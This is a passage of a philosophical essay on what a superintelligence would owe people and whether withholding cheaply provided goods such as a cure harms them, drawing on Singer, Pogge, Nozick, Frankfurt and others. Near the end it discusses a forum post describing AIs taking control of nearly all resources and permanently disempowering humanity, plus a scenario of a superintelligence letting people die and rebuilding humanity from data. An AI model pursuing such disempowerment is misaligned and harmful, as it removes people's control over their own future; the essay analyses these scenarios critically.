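Opportunity cost makes the "trivial" condition even harder to meet. Singer's stronger principle accounts for this, since he counts failing to promote a comparable good as a sacrifice. As an example of resources going elsewhere, he notes that Britain had by then given £14.75 million to help the refugees, while its share of the development costs of Concorde, the supersonic airliner, was already more than £275 million.

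Suppose a superintelligence could use an hour of computing to raise either one person's welfare from 90 to 95 or Ana's from 40 to 70. The electricity costs almost nothing, but if the hour goes to the person at 90, Ana misses out on a gain of 30 units. A more capable agent might still face this problem, because it could also do more good with the hour. Using resources for minor improvements means giving up larger benefits unless no serious needs remain or the resources can't help meet them.

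Information is an exception. Finding a cure may take a lot of research that could have gone into another disease, but telling a second hospital how to make it uses almost no resources that others need. So a superintelligence that already knows how to cure Ana has much less of an excuse for keeping quiet than one that would first have to find the cure. This may be one reason withheld medical knowledge seems a particularly clear case of help that takes little to provide.

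Some goods can't be given to one person without taking them from someone else, and that other person's loss doesn't shrink as the supplier becomes more powerful. A superintelligence might be able to give everyone a faster car, but it couldn't give everyone the fastest car in town. If it gave every student the top mark, the mark would no longer distinguish any of them.

Other goods depend on who gives them. In Thomson's example, only Fonda's hand will do. She says it would be less nice, though no doubt well meant, if her friends flew to the West Coast and carried him back. To provide Fonda's touch, a superintelligence would have to persuade him or, if he refused, force him. His touch might still save her life if he gave it unwillingly, but force would destroy many other human goods. If a woman wants her brother to forgive her, a superintelligence can't forgive her on his behalf, and words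 it compelled him to say would not be forgiveness. The same is true of friendship and most apologies. Step (3) of the argument, that a superintelligence could supply almost every good at trivial cost, therefore has to exclude some of the goods people care about most.

### An agent for whom nothing is costly

If an agent could owe people help just because it would give up little by helping, this should be clearest for an agent that would give up nothing, such as the all-powerful God that philosophers of religion have discussed at length. Many have thought that if such a God were also perfectly good, he would therefore prevent suffering unless there were a good reason to allow it. The argument from evil relies on this thought and treats the suffering in the world as evidence that no such God exists.

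In *God's Own Ethics* (2017), Mark Murphy rejects this idea. He denies that an "Anselmian being", meaning an absolutely perfect one, must have "familiar welfare-oriented" goodness. Miller, in *Review of God's Own Ethics*, explains that a being with this sort of goodness aims to prevent losses of well-being to rational beings. Murphy thinks a perfect being would never intend evils but may choose whether to promote its creatures' welfare, and needs no reason for choosing not to.

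Murphy borrows the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between requiring and justifying reasons. A requiring reason makes it irrational not to act, other things being equal, while a justifying reason makes acting rational but optional. Someone might have a justifying reason to learn the cello, for example, without being irrational if she never does. According to a review of *God's Own Ethics* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Murphy holds that creatures' welfare gives a perfect being justifying reasons to promote it, but no requiring ones.

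To show this, Murphy goes through the standard explanations of why we have reason to care about one another's good, which he summarizes in *Divine Rationality, Divine Morality, and Divine Love*. Hobbesians appeal to our vulnerability and need for one another's cooperation, Humeans to our natural sympathy, and Aristotelians to norms that belong to human beings as a kind. Kantians argue that each of us is only one person among others who are equally real, so if we disvalue our own pain, consistency requires us to disvalue theirs. Murphy argues that none of these explanations applies to a perfect being. This doesn't surprise him, because a fact is always a reason *for* some agent, and it can be a reason for one agent but not for a very different one.

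The philosopher Jeff Jordan objects that Murphy has overlooked rationality. A perfectly rational agent knows which ends are worth pursuing. A world with pointless suffering is worse than an otherwise similar world without it, so a perfectly rational being wouldn't bring about the worse one unless something counted in its favour. Jordan considers it obvious that the amount of pointless evil affects how good a world is.

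Murphy replies that his book is about exactly this, since requiring reasons are reasons that a rational agent must act on. He agrees that suffering is bad for those who suffer and that all humans should care about it. But he thinks an agent has reason to care about someone's suffering only if it has reason to care about that person, and that a perfect being makes no mistake if it doesn't care about particular creatures. He says philosophers have long debated whether suffering must matter to every rational agent, so Jordan can't assume an answer.

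Many readers will share Jordan's view that suffering gives any rational agent who could easily prevent it a reason to do so. If he is right, a perfect being that allowed pointless suffering would be making a mistake about what is worth doing, but it would not necessarily be denying anyone her due. A chess player who overlooks a winning move also makes a mistake, though nobody was entitled to the move. Jordan's objection would show that the superintelligence has a requiring reason to cure Ana, but not that Ana has a right to be cured.

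Murphy's argument applies only partly to a superintelligence. A superintelligence that people could still switch off would have a Hobbesian reason to cooperate with them. If it had pains or interests of its own, the Kantian explanation might apply to it as well as it does to us. The argument from cheap provision stipulates that the superintelligence is benevolent, so it already has a motive that serves the same function as Humean sympathy. That motive explains why it would want to help Ana, but if the cure were hers by right, she would be entitled to it even from a supplier that didn't care about her. The absence of cost doesn't give her that right, whether or not the supplier cares. It only removes an excuse for not helping, which matters only if the supplier would otherwise have needed one.

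On Murphy's account, a being that owes people nothing can still bind itself to them by adopting a "contingent ethics", meaning norms it imposes on itself. It might, for example, promise that everyone who submits to its will shall have a life worth living. Thomson similarly says that parents who take a baby home instead of giving it up for adoption have assumed responsibility for it and given it rights, so they can't withdraw their support just because they now find it difficult to continue. A superintelligence that promised to treat everyone who fell ill would likewise owe Ana her treatment. Such rights can survive when helping becomes harder, so they can't be grounded in how easy it is to help.

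### A narrower second step

The most defensible replacement for step (2) is that an agent owes a person what she seriously needs if it could meet that need, for her and for everyone else in the same position, with only a trivial total loss. The total has to include what the resources could otherwise have done and any losses to third parties. The agent may owe her more if it has made promises or if what it controls was partly hers to begin with, as with the jointly owned chocolates. But it then owes her the extra whether or not the loss from supplying it is trivial.

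How much this gives Ana depends on where serious need ends, which people will dispute. If it ends at 70, she is owed partial treatment but not the cure, even if the cure would have been just as easy to provide. It would be strange for a benevolent agent to stop at 70 in that case, and we could fairly call the agent mean, as we would the boy who owns all the chocolates, but the narrower step (2) does not make stopping there a harm.

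If Thomson is right that nobody has a right even to the easiest rescue, the narrower step fails too, and the loss on the duty-based baseline is zero at 40 as well. Her reason for denying the right is much less convincing when someone's life is at stake than when a boy would like a chocolate. Still, she would agree that the superintelligence ought to treat Ana and that refusing would be indecent. She also allows for laws that require minimal decency of people who owe a stranger nothing.

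## How much would be owed as capacity grows

Serious need may limit what an agent owes, but that limit can change as new goods become available. A doctor in 1920 did nothing wrong by failing to give a pneumonia patient penicillin, which had not yet been discovered, but a hospital that withheld it in 1950 would have been guilty of neglect. If entitlements grew like this with every advance, a superintelligence would harm people by withholding a new good from the day it learned to supply it. The argument from easy provision would then hold even if entitlements were limited to serious need.

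Philosophers have already argued at length about a real case of growing capacity. Over the last two centuries, part of the world became rich while severe poverty continued elsewhere. Whether the rich harm the poor by allowing this poverty to continue depends largely on the baseline for harm.

### Pogge on avoidable poverty

Thomas Pogge wrote *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) for readers who accept a strict duty not to harm people but only a weak duty to help them. He argued that such readers should still want to end severe poverty, because the citizens of rich countries and the ruling elites of most poor ones are harming the poor. In his view, they do this by imposing global rules, such as those on tariffs, borrowing and the sale of natural resources, under which poverty foreseeably continues.

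This claim relies on a moralized baseline. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge holds that the rich harm the poor insofar as the poor are worse off than anyone would be under a just global order. The word "anyone" makes the claim more modest than it looks, because it sets the baseline at the level of the worst-off people under that order. If that level is 50, a woman at 30 has suffered a harm of 20, even if she would have become a surgeon and reached 85. Jonas's formula, which would use her own level of 85, might put the harm at 55.

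Pogge also asks fairly little of a just order, which must fulfil human rights only as far as is reasonably possible. He expects nearly everyone to accept this standard and most people to think it too low. To show how little it would take from the rich, he imagines a world with our distribution of income whose inhabitants have only just come into existence. The powerful take 80 per cent of everything, and the poor lack secure access to basic necessities that another 1 per cent would buy. Hardly anyone would think the powerful have the better claim to that 1 per cent. Readers who resist the same conclusion about the actual world must believe that history has strengthened the claim of the rich or weakened that of the poor, and Pogge thinks they are wrong.

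Capacity matters because of the words "reasonably possible". As the world gets richer, severe poverty becomes easier to avoid, so Pogge concludes that its persistence becomes more of a scandal. *Severe Poverty as a Violation of Negative Duties* (2005) is the longer reply to his critics from which the baselines essay comes. In it, he cites a commission led by the economist Jeffrey Sachs, which estimated that medical care costing about $60 billion a year could prevent some 8 million deaths annually in poor countries. That works out at $7,500 for each death prevented.

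On this view, growing capacity can turn a shortfall into a harm and make the complaint more serious, but it doesn't make the shortfall larger. Suppose the floor for Ana is 70. While no treatment exists, her being at 40 is a misfortune but not an injustice. Once others can easily provide partial treatment, leaving her at 40 harms her by 30. The discovery of a cure makes the neglect harder to excuse, but the harm is still 30, because nobody owes her more than 70. To conclude that a superintelligence harms people by withholding almost anything, we would have to let capacity raise the floor too, which Pogge's minimal standard doesn't do.

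Pogge's account also covers only people who live under rules that somebody imposes on them. He allows that there may be a duty to set up common institutions where human rights require it, but he puts that question aside, citing an example of human rights deficits on Venus. A superintelligence that had never had anything to do with Ana would be in a similar position toward her as we are toward the Venusians. One that ran the economy and the hospitals would be imposing an order on her, so his standard would apply to it.

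### Risse's historical baseline and the slavery parallel

The most direct challenge to Pogge's account of harm is Mathias Risse's *Do We Owe the Global Poor Assistance or Rectification?* Risse argues that the global order has been very good for the poor. He cites the fall in the share of the world's people living on less than a dollar a day, in adjusted terms, from three-quarters in 1820 to slightly more than a fifth by about 2000. Between 1950 and 1999, life expectancy in developing countries rose from 44 to 64 years, and infant mortality worldwide fell from 156 to 54 deaths per 1,000 live births.

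These comparisons use a temporal baseline. Risse knows that many people will find it naive, so he considers two others. The first is counterfactual: how the poor would have fared if Europeans had never conquered the rest of the world. Risse thinks we have no idea, because there is no second world to compare with ours, whereas we can estimate how Poland would have developed outside the European Union by looking at similar countries. The second is a state of nature in which people divide resources fairly. Risse replies that falling short of it shows only that things are not as they should be, not who is to blame. This leaves the temporal baseline, by which the global order has benefited the poor, though he calls that order incompletely just and thinks it needs reform.

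Pogge doesn't dispute the averages, but he points to the poorest people. The number living on less than $2 a day was 2,497 million in 1987 and 2,505 million in 2004, although their share of the world's population fell from 50 to 39 per cent. His main reply is that improvement doesn't answer the complaint of someone whose suffering others could still easily prevent. He imagines a defender of slavery in the United States of 1845 who argues that slaves are eating better, that they make up a shrinking share of the population and that whippings are declining. Even if all this were true, it would not weaken the slaves' claim to freedom.

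Risse had anticipated a version of this objection, in which African-Americans were better off under the Jim Crow segregation laws than they had been under slavery. He answered that their case differed from global poverty in three ways. The laws gave them an inferior status, an identifiable group was responsible, and everyone involved belonged to one society with shared institutions. Pogge thinks the last two are also true of the global order. He grants the point about status but denies that it matters much. If American law had allowed anyone of any race to fall into hereditary slavery by failing to repay a debt, he argues, a steady improvement in the slaves' diet would still not have justified that law.

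The slavery parallel is a convincing objection to the temporal baseline. A superintelligence might have a cure for Ana's illness but release only a slightly better treatment each year, so that she goes from 40 to 42 and then to 44. On the temporal baseline, it never harms her because she gains every year. That is absurd if she was entitled to the cure from the beginning.

But the parallel doesn't show that she was entitled to it. We already know that slaves have a claim to be free, because their owners hold them by force. Someone who thinks the rich merely fail to help the poor can agree with everything Pogge says about 1845 and deny that it applies to the rich. Pogge has to show that the rich are imposing poverty on people, and that depends on what a just order would be like.

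### Patten's dilemma

In *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, Alan Patten argues that any standard Pogge sets for a just order will be either too weak to condemn most poverty or too strong for the readers Pogge hoped to persuade.

Suppose first that a just order is one with fair procedures. Rich countries would have to open their markets on the same terms as poor ones, stop subsidizing their farmers and accept fairer rules on finance and patents. Patten illustrates the comparison with invented figures. If 18 million people a year die of poverty under the actual rules, and only 2 million would die under fair ones, the actual rules cause 16 million deaths a year. Even a libertarian would find it hard to deny that this is harm.

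But Patten finds this gap far too large to be credible. Many governments would go on neglecting their poorest citizens even under perfectly fair trade rules, as some rich democracies do now. If fair rules would prevent only 6 million of the 18 million deaths, the other 12 million would die without having been harmed by the rich. Pogge could say that nobody outside their countries owes them anything more, except perhaps charity. Or he could accept a further duty to help them, but then he would be treating poverty as a matter of helping the poor, which he had told us to stop doing.

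Alternatively, a just order might be one with good results, in which nobody needlessly falls below a minimum level of access to essential goods. Patten tests this with two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade on equal terms. Everyone in Rich is comfortable, but some people in Poor are below the minimum. If Poor could put tariffs on Rich's goods while Rich put none on Poor's, everyone in both countries would be above the minimum. By this standard, Rich counts as harming Poor when it insists on equal terms.

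Patten raises two objections to this. The first is that affluent citizens of Poor might be able to solve the problem through domestic reforms, and it seems unfair to blame Rich if those citizens refuse. Pogge does hold that rich people in poor countries share responsibility for global arrangements and their own national ones, but that doesn't settle how to divide the duty. The second objection is that a duty not to impose institutions that fail to help is just a duty to help under another name. Patten calls this "relabeling", and it is a version of the complaint that a duty-based baseline can't explain why anyone has the duty.

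*An Objection to Pogge*, a set of lecture slides, quotes Pogge's answer, in which he rejects any merely formal standard of justice. He says his human rights standard is still a negative constraint, because it restricts which institutions people may impose on others and doesn't require them to help anyone.

Steven Daskal thinks this leaves an ambiguity. *Confining Pogge's Analysis of Global Poverty to Genuinely Negative Duties* (2013) compares a duty not to take part in institutions that kill people with a duty not to take part in institutions that fail to rescue them. Both are prohibitions, but anyone who thinks killing is worse than failing to rescue will also think it worse to take part in institutions that kill. The duty not to take part in institutions that fail to rescue is therefore only as strong as the duty to rescue. Similarly, we must distinguish institutions that generate poverty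 from those that fail to prevent it. Daskal concludes that we do have some negative duties to the poor, but that Pogge has overstated them.

The same distinction applies to a health service run by a superintelligence. If it makes Ana ill, she has the kind of complaint that even Pogge's libertarian readers must take seriously. If it fails to cure an illness she would have had anyway, describing the failure as "imposing a health service that doesn't cure people" doesn't make her complaint stronger.

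Some philosophers think Pogge doesn't need to appeal to harm. Daskal quotes Joshua Cohen, who calls it a "theological distraction from a moral disgrace" to worry about who caused a person's severe suffering when one could end it with relatively little sacrifice. Pogge replies that people respond better to the charge that they are causing harm, and that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. He thinks killing a child in Mali to gain $80 is worse than letting the child die to save $80. Pablo Gilabert (2005), in *The duty to eradicate global poverty*, partly agrees with Cohen. He holds that harming the poor is sufficient but not necessary for owing them assistance as a matter of justice, and that such duties can be enforceable.

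Patten's dilemma is more acute for a superintelligence. Under the procedural standard, it could leave Ana at 40 because she can't pay, and this wouldn't count as harming her as long as it traded honestly and kept its contracts. Under the substantive standard, it harms anyone who is below the minimum when a feasible alternative would lift her above it. A sufficiently capable agent nearly always has such an alternative, so whether it harms someone depends almost entirely on where the minimum is. Anyone who uses the substantive standard therefore has to say openly how much people are owed.

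### Four rules for what is owed

As an agent becomes more capable, there are at least four ways in which its duties might respond:

- **A fixed floor.** The agent owes each person a certain level of welfare, and this level stays the same however capable the agent becomes.
- **Fixed needs, met by the best current means.** The list of needs stays the same, but the agent owes people the best available way of meeting them.
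- **A share of what is produced.** The agent owes each person a fraction of its output, to use as she likes.
- **Everything it can supply.** The agent owes people every improvement that it could easily provide.

All of these rules except the share can use the cost test from the narrower version of step (2), which counts the total cost of doing the same for everyone in the same position. Let B be the highest level to which the agent could bring a person while still passing this test, and let N be the level at which her needs are fully met. A fixed floor F gives her a claim to F or B, whichever is lower. The needs rule gives her a claim to N or B, whichever is lower, and the everything rule gives her a claim to B. As B rises, what the agent owes her therefore stops growing at F under the floor rule and at N under the needs rule, but keeps growing under the everything rule.

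The share rule works differently because it gives people resources and not particular goods. Suppose that partial treatment takes one unit of resources, the cure takes four, and a further improvement that would bring Ana from 90 to 95 takes 20. Her share is one ten-thousandth of the average output per person. That average is 10,000 units when partial treatment is the best on offer, 20,000 when the cure arrives and 50,000 when the further improvement does. Her share is therefore worth one unit, then two, then five. With the floor at 70 and her need for health fully met at 90, the rules give these results:

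| Rule | Owed when partial treatment is the best available | Owed once the cure exists | Owed once the further improvement exists | Harm if she then gets only partial treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed floor | 70 | 70 | 70 | None |
| Fixed needs, best current means | 70 | 90 | 90 | 20 |
| Share of output | 70 | 70 | 90 | 20 |
| Everything it can supply | 70 | 90 | 95 | 25 |

Now suppose Ana has been cured and the superintelligence doesn't raise her from 90 to 95. This harms her only under the everything rule, which is the only rule that makes every withheld good a harm. Under it, the superintelligence still owes her whatever else it could easily add, however much it has already given her.

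A share is not necessarily less demanding than everything the agent can easily supply. If Ana's share were one per cent, it would be worth 500 units at the last stage, enough for the further improvement 25 times over. Giving people one per cent of all output might also be more than a trivial loss for the superintelligence. But once it had given Ana her share, it could refuse her anything else without harming her, at least if she could use the share to get what she wanted.

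The penicillin example is probably the best ordinary evidence that capacity affects what people are owed, and it supports the needs rule. Patients already had a claim to treatment for pneumonia, so when penicillin became available in the 1940s, they were owed it without needing a new right. A fixed floor has trouble explaining this if we base it on what people could achieve when it was set. A floor suitable for 1820, when most of the world lived in extreme poverty, would allow a modern hospital to let children die of diseases that a cheap vaccine prevents.

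It is less clear where the needs rule stops. Suppose a superintelligence could easily stop the ageing of an 85-year-old woman who is as healthy as anyone her age can expect to be. If health means the normal condition of someone her age, she already has what she needs. If it means a body that works well, she needs the treatment and will go on needing it in every decade that follows. In medicine, the second reading makes the needs rule almost as demanding as the everything rule, since the superintelligence would owe her another century of life. The needs rule would still demand less outside medicine, where the superintelligence would not owe her a better singing voice, for example.

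The share rule needs a different kind of support. A share can rise with capacity, but something other than capacity has to explain why a person has a share at all. If a stranger's factory doubles its output, I don't acquire a claim to more of its products just because there are more of them. People who own part of the factory do acquire such a claim, and people whose river it pollutes might too.

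### Sufficiency and urgency

Harry Frankfurt's doctrine of sufficiency offers one reason to think that people's claims have an upper limit. In *On Inequality*, he argues that what matters morally is that each person has enough money, and that economic equality is not important in itself. If everyone had enough, he argues, it would not particularly matter that some people had more.

If we extend the doctrine from money to other goods, it conflicts with the everything rule. Someone at 90 who could be at 95 probably has enough already, and an agent's ability to give her more doesn't change that. But *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains that by "enough" Frankfurt means a standard of reasonable contentment, which can vary with a person's aims and circumstances. The article also argues that his original case for the doctrine has critical problems.

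The variation matters more once a superintelligence exists. Before anyone could stop ageing, a woman might have been reasonably content to expect to live to 90. Once her neighbours plan to live past 200, she may no longer be content with that, and her discontent may seem reasonable. What counts as enough would then rise with capacity after all, because greater capacity changes what people aim for. A defender of Frankfurt could insist that contentment is reasonable whenever a life is going well by some fixed standard, but this turns the doctrine into a fixed floor and gives up much of what made it distinctive.

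Even if people's aims expand, wanting something strongly need not give them a strong claim to it. T. M. Scanlon's best-known example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Although he wants the monument more than the food, his claim on others for help building it isn't as strong as a claim for help getting enough to eat. *Preference and urgency* (1975) calls a standard for comparing claims subjective if it depends only on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. Subjective standards give the wrong answer about the monument, and Scanlon thinks that in practice we seem to use objective ones.

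Suppose a superintelligence could build the monument as easily as it could provide dinner. Scanlon's distinction implies that dinner should come first if it can't do both, but it is less obvious what follows if it can. Even a weak claim might still have to be met when nothing competes with it. Urgency was a way of ranking demands on limited help, and a low ranking doesn't by itself show that a demand is no claim at all. To resist the everything rule, we have to add something like sufficiency, or the view from the case of Fonda's hand that need is what grounds a claim.

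Scanlon also admits that the reasons for using objective standards seem inconclusive and possibly circular. For instance, we might call food more urgent than a monument partly because we already think people ought to help one another with food. If so, urgency can't be an independent reason for requiring help with food but not with monuments. Still, the judgement about the monument is more secure than any theory that would explain it, and few people would give it up because monuments had become cheap to build.

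### Duties that rise with resources in international law

International law already has duties that grow with capacity. The main example is the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty. Article 2(1) requires each state to take steps "to the maximum of its available resources" towards fully realizing the rights in the treaty. A rich state and a poor one that have ratified it therefore recognize the same rights, but the rich state must do more to realize them.

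The UN committee that monitors the treaty also holds, in General Comment 3 (1990), that every state has minimum core obligations. If a significant number of people in a country lack essential food, primary health care, basic shelter or the most basic education, the state is on the face of it failing in its duties. It can plead a lack of resources only if it shows that it made every effort to meet these needs as a priority with the resources it had, including help available from other countries.

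The Covenant requires a state to use the "maximum" of its available resources to realize a particular list of rights, which is narrower than the everything rule. A rich state doesn't breach the treaty by failing to build someone a monument. But the wording of some rights on the list makes the Covenant more open-ended than a floor. Article 12 recognizes a right to the highest attainable standard of health, and Article 11 includes the continuous improvement of living conditions. What is attainable depends on medicine, so the right to health fits the needs rule. Continuous improvement has no obvious end, so a state that could draw on a superintelligence might have to do a great deal to comply with Article 11.

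Article 15(1)(b) adds a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress and its applications. Applying this right to health, the committee says in General Comment 25 (2020) that states should make available to everyone, without discrimination, the best available applications of science that are necessary for the highest attainable standard of health. Once a cure for Ana's illness exists, partial treatment is no longer the best available application, so a state that could provide the cure could not rely on having met last year's standard. This duty follows the needs rule, so it does not cover everything that science makes possible.

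The Covenant is good evidence that people can accept duties tied to capacity without accepting the everything rule. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would owe, because the Covenant's duties fall on states, which have taxpayers and territories and took on the duties by ratifying a treaty. If a private superintelligence had the cure, the Covenant would give Ana's government reasons to buy, regulate or negotiate, but it would not by itself make the superintelligence a party to it.

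### Proposals for sharing what a superintelligence produces

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Nick Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn (2020) argue that a good transition to machine superintelligence should have several features, including universal benefit. On their view, everyone alive at the transition should get some share of the gains, because everyone will have been exposed to its risks whether or not they agreed to it.

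This satisfies the share rule and gives it the support it needed. People's claim to a share comes from the risk that others imposed on them, as with the factory that pollutes a river, so it would not disappear if the benefits turned out to be costly to distribute, and even people who needed nothing would have it. But the share could be very small, and compensation for a risk doesn't obviously have to grow with the profits of whoever imposed it.

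Bostrom and his co-authors also propose magnanimity, the principle that a wide range of values should be realized if this takes only a minute fraction of total resources. They mean values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy and that people have little reason to oppose apart from the resources required, such as basic welfare and a guaranteed income for everyone. This proposal is the closest to the everything rule, because it reaches well beyond serious need and makes the small share of resources required a central condition. It would probably include the monument, if building it bothered nobody.

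But they offer magnanimity as an aim for policy, not as something each person can claim. Someone could fully endorse that aim and still think that a superintelligence that overlooked the monument was ungenerous but did not harm the man who wanted it. Their restriction to values that resources can satisfy also excludes unlimited demands, since no allocation would be enough for a man who wants as many galaxies as possible.

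Another proposal puts the duty on companies. *The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that AI firms commit in advance to giving away a substantial part of any extraordinarily large profits. This also fits the share rule, but the duty comes from a promise, so a firm that refused to sign would owe nothing under the clause.

Vladimir Nesov's 2025 forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes what might happen without such an agreement. He argues that if development continues on its current course, AIs may end up controlling almost everything while giving humanity a very good life on a tiny fraction of the available resources. They would need to care about human welfare only slightly, much as people would probably save a civilization of intelligent octopuses from extinction if doing so were safe and took almost no effort. Technologically mature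 AIs would also have no use for human labour, so they would have no reason to mistreat people to extract something from them, as farmers do with animals.

Nesov expects that a superintelligence would arrange life about as well as possible with whatever resources humanity received. Providing know-how would require no extra resources, and only matter and computation would be scarce. He estimates that about four billion galaxies are within reach. If humanity got one of them, with 100 billion stars, each of eight billion people could have a dozen stars, while the AIs kept more than 99.9999999 per cent of the total.

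Such a life would easily satisfy a fixed floor. It would also satisfy the needs rule, unless people need to grow without limit. Nesov regrets that they could not keep growing. With so little matter, no human mind could develop to the level of the strongest AIs, and humanity would run out of supplies sooner, though still in the very distant future. Whether one galaxy satisfies the share rule depends on what the right share is.

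Preserving "humanity" need not include saving the people now alive. One reply to the post describes a less generous possibility, in which a superintelligence lets them die and later rebuilds humanity from genetic data and old internet archives. This might preserve the future of humanity in Nesov's sense, but it would do nothing for Ana. All four rules concern what an agent owes to particular people, so under none of them would a flourishing civilization of other people be a substitute for treating her.

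The argument from easy provision is harder to apply when the AIs do look after existing people. They supply every good that takes little from them and withhold only the other galaxies, the one thing even a superintelligence can't make more of. They could not use any galaxy they gave up. Giving humanity a second galaxy would be a trivial loss to them, but they would have to give up a great many before humanity's position changed much. So if we count the total loss, the AIs have met even the everything rule.

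Yet Nesov regards permanent disempowerment as an enormous loss, and many readers will agree. If that loss wrongs people, it can't be because they would be easy to help. Nesov points out that humanity is currently the only known intelligent species in a position to claim those resources, which suggests a complaint more like that of the younger brother whose older brother ate his half of the chocolates. Whether anyone can own a galaxy that nobody has visited is a difficult question, but the answer doesn't depend on how easy it would be to give one away.

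## Dependence, sole suppliers and conditional offers

As the cases of promises and the jointly owned chocolates showed, an agent can owe people a good for reasons unrelated to how easily it could supply it. It can also owe them the good because it led them to give up their own ways of getting it, or because it stopped somebody else from supplying it. Each of these grounds limits how much people can claim and affects what the agent may ask for in return.

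### Promises and reliance

Suppose the superintelligence promises Ana the cure, which would bring her to 90, so she gives up a hospital place that would have brought her to 70. Then it changes its mind and she stays at 40. The natural view is that it owes her what it promised, so it has harmed her by 50. But Robert Goodin's account of promises in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) might support a smaller figure. According to *Promises and Contracts*, an article about the book, Goodin thinks promises bind us because they make other people vulnerable by leading them to rely on us. Ana lost the hospital's treatment by relying on the promise, which suggests a harm of 30.

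The larger figure seems right. If Ana had never had a hospital place, she would have given up nothing by trusting the superintelligence, but it would still be breaking its word. Goodin could rightly reply that it has betrayed her trust, but that doesn't explain why she can claim a cure and not just an apology.

His account works better for a settled practice, where nobody has promised anything. If the superintelligence has treated everyone in Ana's town for ten years, she might reasonably have let her place on the hospital's waiting list lapse. In that case it doesn't have to treat her forever, but it should give her enough warning to make other arrangements before it stops, or partial treatment if it is too late for that. A man who has driven his neighbour to work for a year doesn't owe her lifts until she retires, though he shouldn't stop without warning on the day of her job interview.

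### Dependence

Goodin applies the same idea well beyond promises. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, he derives all our moral responsibilities from one principle, that we must protect other people's interests to the extent that they are specially vulnerable to or dependent on our choices. *Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* quotes him as saying that these responsibilities "both precede and constrain any bargain" between the parties. For example, parents must feed their baby whether or not they agreed to.

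On this principle, the superintelligence can be responsible for Ana without having done anything to become so. It is enough that she depends on it because nobody else can treat her. We also think that the only doctor on an island has a greater responsibility for a sick islander than any one of fifty doctors in a city has for a sick resident.

But the principle gives little support to the idea that a superintelligence owes people almost everything. If only one singer can sing a certain song well, her admirers depend on her for it, but they are not vulnerable to her. Someone at 90 who could be at 95 is in much the same position as the admirers. It is also unclear whether the principle gives Ana an entitlement. Tronto, in a review of the collection *Vulnerability*, describes Goodin's argument as consequentialist. On such an argument, an agent could have a responsibility to treat Ana because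 treatment would do good, even if she had no claim against the agent.

People have a stronger complaint against a supplier that stops if it made them dependent. Suppose a superintelligence gives away food, farms close because nobody buys from them, and after thirty years hardly anyone knows how to farm. If it then stops, people will starve who would have eaten if it had never started. It has put them in the position of the jaguar that can no longer hunt because it lives in a zoo. As long as they can't farm for themselves, it owes them at least as much food as their farms would have produced, which may be much less than it has been giving them.

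The remedy need not be limited to supplying food. Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds argue in *Why Bioethics Needs a Concept of Vulnerability* that a proper response to vulnerability can include building people's resilience and autonomy as well as protecting them from harm. The superintelligence could teach people to farm again, and it would have met its obligation once they could feed themselves.

The superintelligence can't simply retire, because it could foresee that people would have no other supplier. One might object that it only competed with the farmers, as a new baker competes with an old one. On this view, a baker who retires owes his customers nothing, but his customers can find another baker.

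In an older version of this dispute, the French socialist Charles Fourier held that society owed everyone a guaranteed minimum because civilization had deprived people of the liberty to gather food, pasture animals and hunt. Nozick replies in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that this is too strong, since compensation would be due only to people for whom civilization was a net loss. By that standard, nobody has a complaint until the free food stops, because while it keeps coming everyone is better off than when they farmed.

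### The water hole and the medical researcher

Nozick's book is the best-known philosophical defence of libertarianism. On his theory, people own whatever they have justly acquired from nature or justly received from someone else, even if others need it more. But he accepts a version of John Locke's condition that anyone who takes something from nature must leave "enough and as good" for others. In his version, taking a thing must not leave others worse off because they are no longer free to use it, unless the taker compensates them.

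Nozick holds that a person may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. Nor may he charge whatever he likes if there were plenty of water holes when he took his and all the others have since dried up through no fault of his own. The owner of the only island in an area may not order a shipwrecked castaway to leave. Nozick thinks the owner's rights never extended far enough to permit these things, so a thirsty traveller's need doesn't override them.

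Nozick takes a very different view of a medical researcher who makes a new drug from easily available chemicals and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher has not made anyone worse off by taking the chemicals, because anyone else can still get them. Nozick compares him with the only surgeon who can perform a certain operation. She has to eat to keep up her strength, but her patients have little reason to complain that she has used up the food. The patient and the thirsty traveller may be equally close to death, and each may depend on a single supplier, but only the traveller's supplier took something that the person in need could otherwise have used.

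A superintelligence that invents Ana's cure using ordinary chemicals resembles the researcher. On Nozick's theory it owes her nothing, however little effort the tablets take to make. He mentions effort in an aside about the film *Yellow Submarine*, whose characters leave a trail of flowers wherever they go. He asks whether people who made things so effortlessly would have a weaker claim to them, but doesn't answer. Even if they would, it wouldn't follow that Ana had a claim to the tablets, and a weak claim to keep something can be enough when nobody else has any claim to it.

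Nozick's theory requires fairly little of someone who violates the condition. He must make people as well off as they would have been if he hadn't taken the resource. Nozick thinks this level is so low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that the condition will matter only in catastrophes. The owner of the water hole has to let travellers drink at a reasonable price, but he doesn't owe them the melons he grows with the water.

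Nozick admits that he has not settled where this baseline lies, and critics think he is too generous to owners. Cohen, in *Nozick on Appropriation*, argues that owning themselves doesn't entitle people to own very unequal amounts of the world's resources. He also points out that markets only transfer existing titles. So even if a superintelligence had paid a fair price for all its land and minerals, its title to them would depend on how their first owners got them. If those resources once belonged to everybody, people might claim a share of what the superintelligence makes from them, as the younger brother could claim half of the jointly owned chocolates. Nozick answers that supporters of collective property also need a theory of why the people living in an area have rights to its minerals that people living elsewhere lack.

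A superintelligence might also learn from what people have written, but reading a medical textbook doesn't use it up, so in Nozick's terms written knowledge is more like the chemicals than the water. Writers might deserve payment for their work, but they would need a different argument to show it.

### Excluding rival suppliers

The comparison with the researcher no longer holds if the superintelligence also prevents anyone else from building another. The researcher leaves other people free to make the drug themselves. Nozick holds that a patent should not stop an independent inventor from using or selling her own invention, since she would have had it without the person who patented it first. If the researcher destroyed the equipment in other laboratories, he could no longer defend his terms by saying that he had deprived nobody of anything.

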